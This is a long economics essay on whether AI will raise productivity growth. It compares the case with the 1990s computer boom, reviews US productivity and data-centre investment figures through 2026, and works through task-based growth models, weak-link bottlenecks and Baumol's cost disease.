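A theory that predicts disappointing results before good ones can excuse almost any disappointment. David and Wright acknowledged that the history of electricity could show it was too early in the 1990s to be disappointed with computers, but couldn't show that a productivity surge must follow. The historical cases are also skewed towards successes. Economists study the dynamo because it eventually raised productivity, and hardly anyone writes about the technologies that firms reorganised around without benefit.

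The J-curve does, however, predict the size of the reorganisation. By the formula above, hiding 1 point of growth a year for five years requires spending on uncounted assets to rise by about 5 percent of output. If firms do that work with their own staff, it takes about two hours of every 40-hour week. Work on that scale would show up in consultants' bills, training budgets and surveys of how people spend their time, so anyone who says that AI's gains are large but hidden should be able to point to it.

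Early adopters should also see gains first, and firms that have changed their work more should see larger gains. The manufacturing study found this pattern among the firms that survived. If firms that rebuilt their processes around AI in 2024 are doing no better by 2028 than similar firms that didn't, the J-curve explanation will be hard to defend.

Under the theory, measured productivity growth should run above true growth once firms stop increasing their spending on reorganisation, but the theory doesn't specify when that will happen. If that spending levels off for several years and productivity stays flat, the investment has failed. To make the forecast testable, its supporters have to say when they expect spending to level off. If the cycle is as long as the one Syverson describes for computer hardware, the forecast would take decades to refute.

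### Whether AI makes reorganising cheaper

AI can write software, map a company's procedures and train its staff, whereas electric motors couldn't design factories. People who expect rapid growth often argue that AI will therefore pay for itself much sooner than earlier technologies did.

How much AI helps depends on which costs it lowers. In the $20 million installation that Brynjolfsson and Hitt described, halving the cost of software alone would save 8 percent of the total. Also halving the cost of consultants, process design and training would bring the saving to 48 percent. AI can probably do a good part of that work, such as moving old records into a new system, testing it and answering employees' questions about it. It can do less about a sales department that won't give up control of prices, or about the months a firm needs to find out how real customers respond.

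David's paper also gives a reason to expect information-based work to change more slowly than factories did. Buildings and steam engines wore out, so every factory owner eventually had to decide whether to replace them with something better. A company's records and routines don't wear out, so managers can put off replacing them indefinitely.

New firms avoid most of this cost because they have nothing to reorganise. In the manufacturing study, young firms and plants lost less from AI, particularly start-ups that aimed to grow by entering new markets. If AI also makes it cheap to start a company, more of the change in the economy could come from new firms taking customers from old ones. An established insurer might need ten years to rebuild its claims department. A new insurer could run on AI from its first day, though it would still need a licence, capital and customers willing to switch.

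## The productivity paradox of computers and the AI statistics of 2026

American companies spent the 1970s and 1980s buying computers and reorganising around them, but national productivity growth stayed low, a mismatch economists called the productivity paradox. The economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review on July 12, 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Reed College's *Case of the Day*). US labour productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year until 1973, but by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, according to *Lessons from Past Productivity Booms* (Ferguson, 2004).

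### Five explanations and how they fared

In 1993 Erik Brynjolfsson sorted the proposed explanations for the paradox into four groups: mismeasurement, lags, redistribution and mismanagement. The following year Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, argued that there was not much of a paradox, because firms did not yet own enough computers to matter.

The case for mismeasurement was that most computers went to finance, trade and other services, whose output is hard to count. A cash machine that works at midnight is useful to customers but barely changes a bank's measured output. This was partly right, but statisticians had struggled to count services before 1973 too, so mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if it had become much worse.

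Redistribution means that a computer can help one firm win customers from another without raising what the two produce together. A faster trading desk, for example, may make money for one bank at the expense of others. Mismanagement means that executives bought computers that weren't worth the money. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt tested the mismanagement explanation on 367 large firms and found that by 1991 a dollar of computer capital was associated with about 80 cents of extra output a year, far more than a dollar of other capital. That return is high even for machines that lose their value in a few years, so large-scale waste is unlikely. Redistribution could still have accounted for part of the return, but not for the rise in national productivity that followed.

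Oliner and Sichel relied on growth accounting, the method that Crafts applied to steam. For computers the formula is:

contribution of computers to growth ≈ computers' share of income × growth of the computer stock

In the early 1990s computer hardware earned about 1.4 percent of business income, and the stock of hardware grew by about 17.5 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives hardware's contribution to economic growth, about 0.25 percentage points a year, which is easy to miss when the economy's growth swings by several points. In the late 1990s the share was 1.8 percent and the stock grew by about 36 percent a year, so the contribution rose to 0.65 points.

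The small stock of computers and the lags are the explanations that have held up best, and they have different implications for AI. If computers had little effect because firms had few of them, the effect should have grown as fast as spending did. But if firms had to reorganise first, as they did with electric motors, spending alone would not have been enough to raise productivity.

### A faster decade, and its end

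Productivity growth picked up around 1995. Chipmakers began releasing new generations of chips every two years instead of every three, and the quality-adjusted price of computers began falling by about 32 percent a year instead of about 16 percent. Firms responded by buying many more computers. In 2008 Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh divided US labour productivity growth into the part that came from information technology (IT) and the rest.

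| Percentage points a year | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 1.49 | 2.70 | 2.50 |
| From more IT equipment and software per hour worked | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.58 |
| From TFP growth in the industries that make IT | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| From everything else | 0.84 | 1.11 | 1.54 |

IT accounts for 0.94 of the 1.21 percentage points by which productivity growth accelerated after 1995, or nearly four fifths. Oliner and Sichel, using somewhat different data in 2000, put the share at about two thirds. After 2000, IT's contribution fell by more than a third, but productivity growth hardly slowed because other sources contributed more. Both the delayed benefits of reorganisation and the cost-cutting that followed the 2001 recession would produce this pattern, and growth accounting can't separate their effects.

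The industry evidence also linked the acceleration to computers. Stiroh found, according to a January 2005 speech at the Federal Reserve, that productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s in nearly two thirds of US industries, with about 70 percent of all employment, and that the industries using IT most intensively gained the most. Securities brokers automated their trading and back offices. Carmakers installed programmable tools that could build different vehicles on one assembly line. The consulting firm McKinsey found in 2001 that six sectors, including retail and wholesale trade, accounted for nearly all of the net gain. Both findings can be true because gains in many smaller industries were offset by losses in others.

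Growth in output per hour in the business sector then slowed from 3.3 percent a year between 1996 and 2004 to 1.5 percent between 2005 and 2022, according to *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026). The economist John Fernald, who built the San Francisco Fed's productivity series, found that the slowdown began before the financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that made IT or used a lot of it. This suggests that IT had given productivity a one-time boost that had ended.

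Some economists doubt that computers did much for the firms that used them. In *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues compared American manufacturing industries. Excluding the industries that make computers, they found little evidence that IT-intensive industries raised productivity faster than others after the late 1990s. Where output per worker did rise faster, output was falling and employment was falling even faster. If computers had made these industries more efficient, lower costs should have led them to sell more. However, the study covers only manufacturing, and many of the large gains were in trade and finance.

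If American output per hour had kept growing at its 1973–95 pace, it would have been about 11 percent lower in 2006 than it was. Jorgenson and colleagues attribute roughly half of the difference to the extra contribution from IT. The paradox therefore ended with productivity growing about one percentage point a year faster for about a decade. People who said in 1987 that the gains would take time were right, and so were people who thought they would be modest. Even in its best years, the economy grew no faster than it had in the 1960s, although computing power per dollar had risen many thousandfold since then. A person who forecast the computers of 2000 perfectly could still have been badly wrong about growth.

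### American productivity from 2023 to 2026

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8, output per hour in the nonfarm business sector grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026. That was the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Hours worked did not change, so all of the growth came from higher output. The bureau raised the figure from its first estimate of 3.6 percent after the government revised third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026).

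Changes over a full year are steadier. Productivity was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier, and it has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. That is faster than the 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, but almost the same as the 2.2 percent average since 1947. Nonfinancial corporations produced 5.0 percent more per hour than a year earlier, while manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent.

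Brynjolfsson thinks the pickup is the start of AI's productivity gains. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports his view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board also think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, but they think its effect so far is small and the pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI.

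Li's figures help to judge between them.

| Business sector, percent a year | 1996–2004 | 2005–22 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| TFP | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In the computer boom, most of the growth in output per hour came from growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Since 2023, more than half has come from firms giving workers more capital and using their workers and equipment more intensively, which together added 1.3 percentage points a year. TFP growth has risen by only 0.2 points.

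Using workers and equipment more intensively raises measured TFP even if nobody finds a better way of working. If a restaurant's cooks skip their breaks and serve 10 percent more meals from the same kitchen, the restaurant's measured TFP rises by 10 percent, but the gain will disappear when the cooks get tired. Statisticians can't observe effort, but employers who need more output usually lengthen the working week as well as pushing people harder, so economists estimate effort from hours per worker. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that TFP grew by 1.1 percent in the four quarters to the middle of 2026, while utilisation rose by about 1.5 percent, so TFP adjusted for utilisation fell by 0.4 percent.

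That number can change a lot in one quarter. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gives growth of 0.07 percent for the four quarters to March 2026, half a point higher. The August update also doesn't include the strong third quarter, which will probably raise the next figure. No new technology makes an economy less efficient within a year, so a negative figure partly reflects errors in the method. The series is still evidence against a large gain from AI by mid-2026.

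The pattern across industries is no clearer. Li notes that professional services, information, finance and education use AI the most. Of these, only professional services contributed more to national productivity growth, relative to other industries, in 2024 and 2025 than before the pandemic. In the 1990s, the industries that used computers the most led productivity growth.

Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, told the Chinese outlet Yicai that he thinks AI has raised productivity by perhaps 0.5 percent in total since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). He divides companies into those that have lost productivity because they hired people to work out how to use AI, a majority that barely use it, and perhaps 10 percent that have found large gains. Workers reported saving 2.1 percent of all working hours in August 2026. If both figures are right, about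 a quarter of the time saved has turned into output, and the rest may have gone into longer breaks or work that nobody pays extra for. Workers may also have overestimated the time they saved.

### Data centres in GDP

AI has had a much more visible effect on investment. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, more than in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year, which is more than railways or highways took.

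Most of this money adds nothing directly to American GDP, which counts only what people produce in the country. When a company in Virginia buys a $100,000 server made in Taiwan, investment rises by $100,000, but statisticians subtract the same amount for imports. GDP rises only by what local electricians and builders earn for installing it.

Furman estimated the effect with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumed that 75 percent of this went on imports, including about 90 percent of the spending on computers and 10 percent of the spending on construction. The remaining quarter is about 0.3 percent of GDP. The model's estimate is also 0.3 percent, because the extra spending by newly hired workers and the drag from higher interest rates roughly cancel out. The rise in AI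 share prices also made households richer and more willing to spend. Including this effect brings the total to 0.6 percent of GDP and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

A year earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported a much larger figure from Furman, who calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of GDP growth. The 92 percent figure includes spending on imported equipment, but GDP subtracts imports, so the figure overstates what the boom added. It also doesn't show how fast GDP would have grown without the boom. Furman warned at the time that interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown faster.

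His 2026 data support this. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Construction spending on factories fell 22 percent over the year. He estimates that if the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI share prices vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, but there would be no recession.

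These numbers measure demand, meaning what companies spend in the hope of future gains, and not what AI does for those who use it. They are also an imprecise measure of AI spending. According to a July 2026 Federal Reserve note, the capital spending of the largest cloud companies includes projects unrelated to AI, and these companies increasingly lease data centres instead of building them. The note also describes high investment ahead of measurable gains as typical of general-purpose technologies. It is typical of bubbles too. To recover $10 trillion, investors will need customers around the world to pay several percent of American GDP each year, and customers will do that only if AI is worth at least as much to them. Investors are therefore forecasting a far larger impact than the 0.5 percent that Furman sees so far.

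### What GDP leaves out

The statistics may already miss some of AI's benefits, since most chatbot users pay nothing. In 2025, Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the value of this use by asking Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The typical answer was $98. Multiplying by 82 million users and twelve months gives about $97 billion for 2024, roughly 0.3 percent of GDP and many times what Americans paid for the tools.

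Such estimates are uncertain because people are pricing something they have never had to buy, and some of them use the tools for work, whose benefits GDP may already count. But the figure gives a sense of scale. If the value has doubled every year since, it would be about $390 billion in 2026, and GDP would have understated growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year. That correction would be large compared with Furman's total of 0.5 percent, but trivial compared with a forecast of 15 percent growth.

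Changes in quality are another source of error. If a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month in both 2023 and 2026, but the later version does several times as much, real output has risen several times over. Official figures include that gain only if the price index adjusts for quality. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. If statisticians treat such an increase as inflation, they record higher prices instead of higher output. New goods raise a similar problem because a price index can't compare a product's current price with its price in a year when nobody sold it. The figures therefore omit the largest gain, which comes from having the product at all.

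Researchers have tested the mismeasurement explanation before. Productivity growth slowed after 2004 as smartphones and free online services spread, and several researchers suggested that the slowdown was an illusion because the statistics missed the value of these services. In 2017 Chad Syverson found that even the largest estimate of that value covered less than a third of the output lost to the slowdown. Productivity growth also had not slowed more in countries that used more digital technology, though it should have if mismeasurement was the cause. Mismeasurement may make a weak AI effect look weaker, but judging by that episode, it would not hide a boom.

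### Whether AI will match computers

Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist known for his work on automation, expects AI to raise productivity less than computers did. Frey (2026) argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that spreadsheets and search engines gave the same answers as the slower methods they replaced. A page found online, for example, is the same as the page on the library shelf. Generative AI produces new text and code that can be wrong in convincing ways, so someone with the relevant expertise must check it. He calls this the "verification tax". In April 2026 it emerged that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had filed an emergency motion with invented citations, which the opposing lawyers caught.

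The field evidence he cites fits the idea. An AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent on average among customer-support workers, who handle standard questions with answers that are easy to judge. He also cites METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down, but METR's later data already pointed to a small speed-up.

Frey's argument combines a forecast about capability with one about institutions. If models make fewer errors, or flag the ones they make, there is less to check, so someone who expects rapid progress will expect the tax to fall. But a lawyer who signs a motion is liable for it however good the model is, and Frey thinks courts, insurers and professional bodies will take years to settle what counts as adequate checking.

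The argument does not imply that the gain will be less than a point a year, however. Furman, who sees roughly the same weak data, expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, which would repeat the computer boom. He thinks firms use only a small part of what existing models can do, so productivity could grow even if the models stopped improving. He rejects forecasts of 10 percent growth from some in Silicon Valley.

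### Why the data of 2026 cannot settle it

Frey and Furman would expect AI to have a small effect in 2026, as would people who expect explosive growth in the 2030s. A small effect therefore gives neither side a reason to change its mind.

Economists could not tell what was happening during the computer boom either. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that Paul Krugman predicted in 1998, about three years into the boom, that the internet would be no more important to the economy than the fax machine. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster use a statistical model that assumes the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, it gives a 57 percent chance of a high-growth period using labour productivity and 21 percent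 using TFP. When they gave the model only the data up to 1997, both measures were rising, but labour productivity again gave the higher chance of a high-growth period.

This makes them cautiously optimistic, which seems fair, but the comparison has only one precedent. Nobody has counted the times when labour productivity grew faster than TFP and no boom followed.

Year-to-year noise also makes a small acceleration in productivity growth hard to detect. If annual growth has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, roughly as in recent decades, an acceleration of 1 point would take about seven years to exceed the usual threshold of two standard errors. An acceleration of 5 points would exceed it within a year. Supporters of explosive growth will therefore get a clear answer much sooner than people arguing about whether AI resembles computers.

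The best figures to watch are those for which the two sides predict different values. In the table below, the middle column follows the computer boom, and the last column lists results that would be hard to reconcile with the modest-impact view.

| United States | Latest | If AI repeats the computer boom | If its effect is much larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour, averaged over several years | 2.3% a year since 2019 | 2.5 to 3.3% | Above 5% |
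| Growth in TFP adjusted for utilisation | −0.4% in the year to mid-2026 | About 2% | Well above 2%, and still rising |
| Working hours saved by AI | 2.1% | Up by about 1 point a year | Up by 5 points a year or more |
| Industries that use AI most | Only professional services contribute more than before | Most of them do | All of them do, and others follow |

Adjusted TFP is the most useful of these measures because the data-centre boom can't raise it much by itself, whereas the boom raises output per hour for as long as firms keep investing. For the industry figures, Acemoglu and colleagues' study suggests also checking that output is growing, because productivity in an AI-using industry can rise when it cuts staff while its sales shrink.

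Brynjolfsson has a bet on productivity with the economist Robert Gordon, but its threshold is too low to show whether AI is raising productivity. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* says Brynjolfsson wins if nonfarm business productivity grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent so far, so he wins if it averages more than about 0.8 percent a year from now on. Productivity grew faster than that in the slow years before the pandemic, without generative AI.

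## How the tasks AI cannot do limit growth

Economists cannot tell from 2026 statistics how much AI will eventually add to output, so they estimate it from AI's effects on individual tasks. While AI affects only a small part of the economy, they can multiply the share of costs it affects by the fraction saved on those costs. Once AI does a large part of all work, the gain in output depends mainly on the work that people still have to do.

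### Hulten's theorem and a tenfold disagreement

The rule for small changes is Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten:

gain in TFP ≈ share of GDP spent on the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

If call centres cost 1 percent of GDP and AI cuts that cost by 30 percent, total factor productivity rises by 0.3 percent. The people and equipment that call centres no longer need can make other things, and in a competitive market the cost of employing them is a fair measure of what those things are worth. An economist can therefore estimate the gain without knowing where they go next. This calculation fails for large changes, because these alter prices, spending and the value of the workers AI replaces.

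Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a version of this theorem for an estimate he had first circulated in 2024. He assumed that AI could speed up tasks worth 20 percent of GDP. The 23 percent of these in which he expected AI to pay for itself comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, at the costs of the time. The 27 percent saving on labour is the average of gains of 14 and 40 percent in experiments with customer-service workers and analysts. Labour makes up 57 percent of the cost of these tasks. The whole calculation is:

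0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071

Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.71 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percent a year. The MIT Stone Center lists a labour share of 53.5 percent for his calculation, which lowers the ten-year gain to 0.66 percent.

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) applied the same formula using their own reading of the research and got 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year.

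| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Reason for the higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | Their source rates the abilities that jobs need, not the tasks |
| Share of those where AI pays | 23% | 50% | They expect computing costs to fall by 22% a year |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | They add a study of programmers, who gained 56% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | |
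| TFP gain after ten years | 0.71% | 6.8% | |

Aghion and Bunel's inputs are not clearly better than Acemoglu's. Their 60 percent is a share of tasks, which they assume is close to a share of GDP, and Acemoglu had left out the programming study because it tested one narrow task. But Acemoglu's 23 percent implies that AI will get no cheaper in ten years, which was hard to defend even in 2024. Aghion and Bunel's formula gives 0.07 points a year with the lowest inputs they found in the literature and 1.24 with the highest. They also estimated that AI would add 1.3 points a year if it repeated Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s, and 0.8 if it repeated the American computer boom. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, added up projections for 65 US industries and got a similar figure, up to 0.9 points.

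Acemoglu's estimate differs from Aghion and Bunel's because of three inputs, all of which depend on what AI can do and what it costs. We therefore cannot use Acemoglu's estimate to predict what highly capable AI would do, and it does not support the modest-impact view in the strict sense.

### A ceiling on output

If AI could do every task, profitably and with no labour at all, the first three inputs in Acemoglu's formula would be 100 percent and the gain would be 57 percent, but at that scale Hulten's rule no longer holds. For large changes economists use the constant-elasticity production function, which combines the amounts of many tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output Y:

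Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights α reflect how much each task matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is above 1, tasks are substitutes, and unlimited amounts of one can raise output without limit. If σ is below 1, they are complements. With two equally important tasks and σ at 0.5, doing ten times as much of one multiplies output by 1.8, doing a hundred times as much multiplies it by 1.98, and no amount doubles it. When σ is zero, extra work on only one task adds nothing, just as extra wheels add nothing without more bicycle frames.

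Economists call such tasks weak links. On Conversable Economist, Taylor quotes Jones's example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. The shuttle's other parts could not make up for the failed seal.

The simplest case assumes perfect complements (σ = 0). Take a clinic whose nurses spend half their time on paperwork. If AI does all the paperwork for nothing, the nurses can treat twice as many patients, provided that the patients come. If paperwork took 90 percent of their time, they could treat ten times as many. When AI does a share *s* of all work, counted by what the work costs today, and people move to the rest, output rises at most to:

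1 / (1 − *s*) times its old level

For small shares this ceiling is about 1 + *s*, which is Hulten's result for a task that becomes free. For large shares it grows much faster, and at 100 percent there is no ceiling. If tasks are imperfect complements, people can use more of the cheap tasks in place of the expensive ones, and the ceiling rises to (1/(1 − *s*))^(1/(1 − σ)). The table shows both versions. The yearly rates assume the economy reaches the ceiling in 15 years and leave out growth from other sources.

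| Share of work AI does | Output if σ = 0 | Growth per year | Output if σ = 0.3 | Growth per year | Output if σ = 0.3 and the replaced workers stay idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.5% | 1.4 times | 2.1% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4.7% | 2.7 times | 6.8% | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 16.6% | 27 times | 24.5% | 2.7 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 22.1% | 72 times | 33.0% | 3.6 times |
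| 100% | no ceiling | | no ceiling | | no ceiling |

For output to grow by 10 percent a year for 15 years, AI would have to take over 76 percent of today's work if tasks are perfect complements, and 63 percent if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. For growth of 30 percent a year, the shares would be 98 and 94 percent. Weak links alone therefore do not rule out explosive growth, but they do for anyone who expects people to still be doing a quarter of today's work in the early 2040s.

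The last column shows why some published estimates look so small. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti calculate that, with σ at 0.3, GDP would rise by less than 1 percent if AI became infinitely productive at everything software now does, which is about 2 percent of GDP. If AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, GDP would rise by less than 20 percent. Both results hold the other inputs fixed, so the programmers, accountants and lawyers whom AI replaces produce nothing elsewhere. If they could do the remaining work as well as the people and machines already doing it, GDP would rise by almost 80 percent. The actual gain should lie between these last two figures, since an accountant needs time to learn to care for the elderly, and an economy short of machines gains less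 from extra workers.

### Why spending moves to what stays expensive

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described what is now called Baumol's cost disease. When some industries become more productive much faster than others, their products get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and the slow industries come to make up most of the economy. Farming once employed most people and now accounts for a tiny share of GDP in rich countries. Health care accounts for about 18 percent of American GDP.

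An invented economy shows the effect on growth. People spend half their money on goods and half on care, and always want the two in equal amounts. Workers who make goods double their productivity every ten years, but carers never become more productive.

| Years | Output | Growth per year over the last ten years | Share of spending on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | | 50% |
| 10 | 1.33 | 2.9% | 67% |
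| 20 | 1.60 | 1.8% | 80% |
| 30 | 1.78 | 1.1% | 89% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 0.6% | 94% |

Productivity in making goods grows as fast in the fourth decade as in the first, but it contributes less and less to total growth. Applying Hulten's theorem with the first year's shares would therefore greatly overestimate later growth.

Computers have followed this pattern. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti show that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their budgets on it as it got cheaper.

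Growth continued, rather than fading as it does in the table, because machines kept taking over new tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models an economy in which machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining human tasks every year. People move into fewer tasks and do more of each, so output grows at a steady rate. The share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero, but workers still receive about two thirds of income because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. The model can therefore explain how American growth and labour's share of income stayed fairly stable through more than a century of automation. In the model, even near-complete automation need not speed up growth.

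The growth rate in this kind of model is approximately:

growth of output per worker ≈ share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year ÷ (1 − σ)

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over the remaining human tasks in American business at a rate of 1.7 percent a year since 1950. Dividing by 0.7 gives growth of 2.4 percent, close to the actual 2.3 percent for output per hour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income. By the same formula, growth of 10 percent a year requires machines to take over about 7 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. In computer manufacturing, the fastest of the industries they studied, the rate was 4.2 percent.

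### How firm the weak-links forecast is

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 based on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. One review puts the average at 0.3, and newer papers estimate 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits, because some of the substitution researchers observe is automation itself. But the studies cover ordinary changes in wages and prices, and nobody has measured what people do when a third of all work becomes nearly free.

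Their measure of past automation is less reliable. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. From this and the official statistics, they concluded that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and that 87 percent of TFP growth since 1950 would not have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the lower limit of 3.6 points falls to 0.1 and the historical argument mostly fails.

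They also assume that a firm switches to a machine as soon as it costs no more than a person. The switch saves nothing at first, and the gain comes over the following years as the machine improves. AI often doesn't follow this pattern. A model that does a $200 job for $10 saves $190 on the day it comes out.

Jones and Tonetti then use their model to project future growth, assuming that machines also take over research tasks. If machines keep improving faster than people by the historical margin, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than under steady growth. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

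*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, attributes the gap between the two camps largely to economists' belief in weak links. But Jones and Tonetti's two forecasts assume the same weak links, with σ at 0.3, and differ in how fast machines improve, which is much closer to a capability forecast. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes the same point from the other camp. He finds much of Jones's argument sensible, but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than even Jones's fastest scenario allows.

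The fast forecast was wrong about its early years. It starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020 and rises from there, but after the rebound from the pandemic in 2021, American growth stayed below 3 percent in every year to 2025. This is evidence against AI having transformed the economy by 2025, but not against the same acceleration starting later.

### Which bottlenecks would last

Moll and Imas think double-digit growth requires, among other things, that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. They expect spending to move instead to messy jobs, to goods whose value lies in a human relationship, and to scarce physical inputs. Whether better AI would remove one of these bottlenecks depends on which one it is.

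Physical work is the largest bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of all pay goes to cognitive work. If AI did all of that work and none of the rest, output could rise to at most 2 times today's level with perfect complements, or 2.7 times with σ at 0.3. Reaching those levels over 15 years means growth of 4.7 or 6.8 percent a year, and the lower figure is close to Moll and Imas's baseline. This bottleneck is a limit on capability, so it goes away if robots become as good and cheap as manual workers. In May 2026 AI Frontiers reported that robots still struggled to fold laundry and wash dishes. If one person expects growth of 5 percent because robots will lag behind software, and another expects 20 percent because they will catch up, they disagree about AI capability.

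A more capable machine may not help with work that depends on human relationships. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that people will spend a growing share of their income in a "relational sector", where the person who provides something is part of its value. People still watch human chess players, although computers have beaten the best of them since the 1990s. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that this preference will hold where it matters most, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best medical care in the world because it lacked "the human touch". He also distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as literature and hospitality. An economy can keep growing while the amount of supplementary work stays the same, because the price of that work does not rise without limit.

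Even if Imas is right, the relational sector would have to be large to slow growth soon. By the ceiling formula, it would have to cover a quarter to a third or more of today's work to keep growth below 10 percent a year for 15 years. All of American health care is smaller than that, even with billing, scans and drugs included. Imas's argument is stronger over a longer period, because Baumol's effect raises the share of spending that goes to whatever machines cannot supply.

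Land, minerals and energy could be tighter limits than human labour. Workers replaced by AI can move into caring for patients, but they cannot make more land, so the last column of the ceiling table applies. If a fixed resource accounts for 5 percent of costs and σ is 0.3, output can rise at most 3.6 times, or 8.9 percent a year over 15 years. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 20 times. The limit depends heavily on σ, which nobody knows for land or minerals at this scale. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who argues that the world lacks the resources to produce 30 times today's GDP with today's methods. That is right, but a richer economy needn't make 30 times as many cars. It can also build more power stations, though perhaps not quickly.

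Legal responsibility is a bottleneck that governments can remove. According to AI Frontiers, AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to use it must deal with device regulations, malpractice law, insurers' payment codes and state licensing boards. How much this matters depends on what the law requires of the person who signs off on a scan. AI saves no time if a radiologist must read every scan in full, but if the law accepts one minute of review in place of ten, the same radiologist can sign off on ten times as many scans.

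### The last tenth of the work

Restrepo argues that computers will eventually do at least some of the work in every bottleneck task. He assumes that a finite amount of computing can do any job, including physical ones, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. If only people did some essential task, its price would keep rising as the rest of the economy grew, until using computers for it became worthwhile, however much computing it needed. From then on, output grows as fast as the supply of computing. People still earn wages, but never more than it would cost to replace them with computers, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

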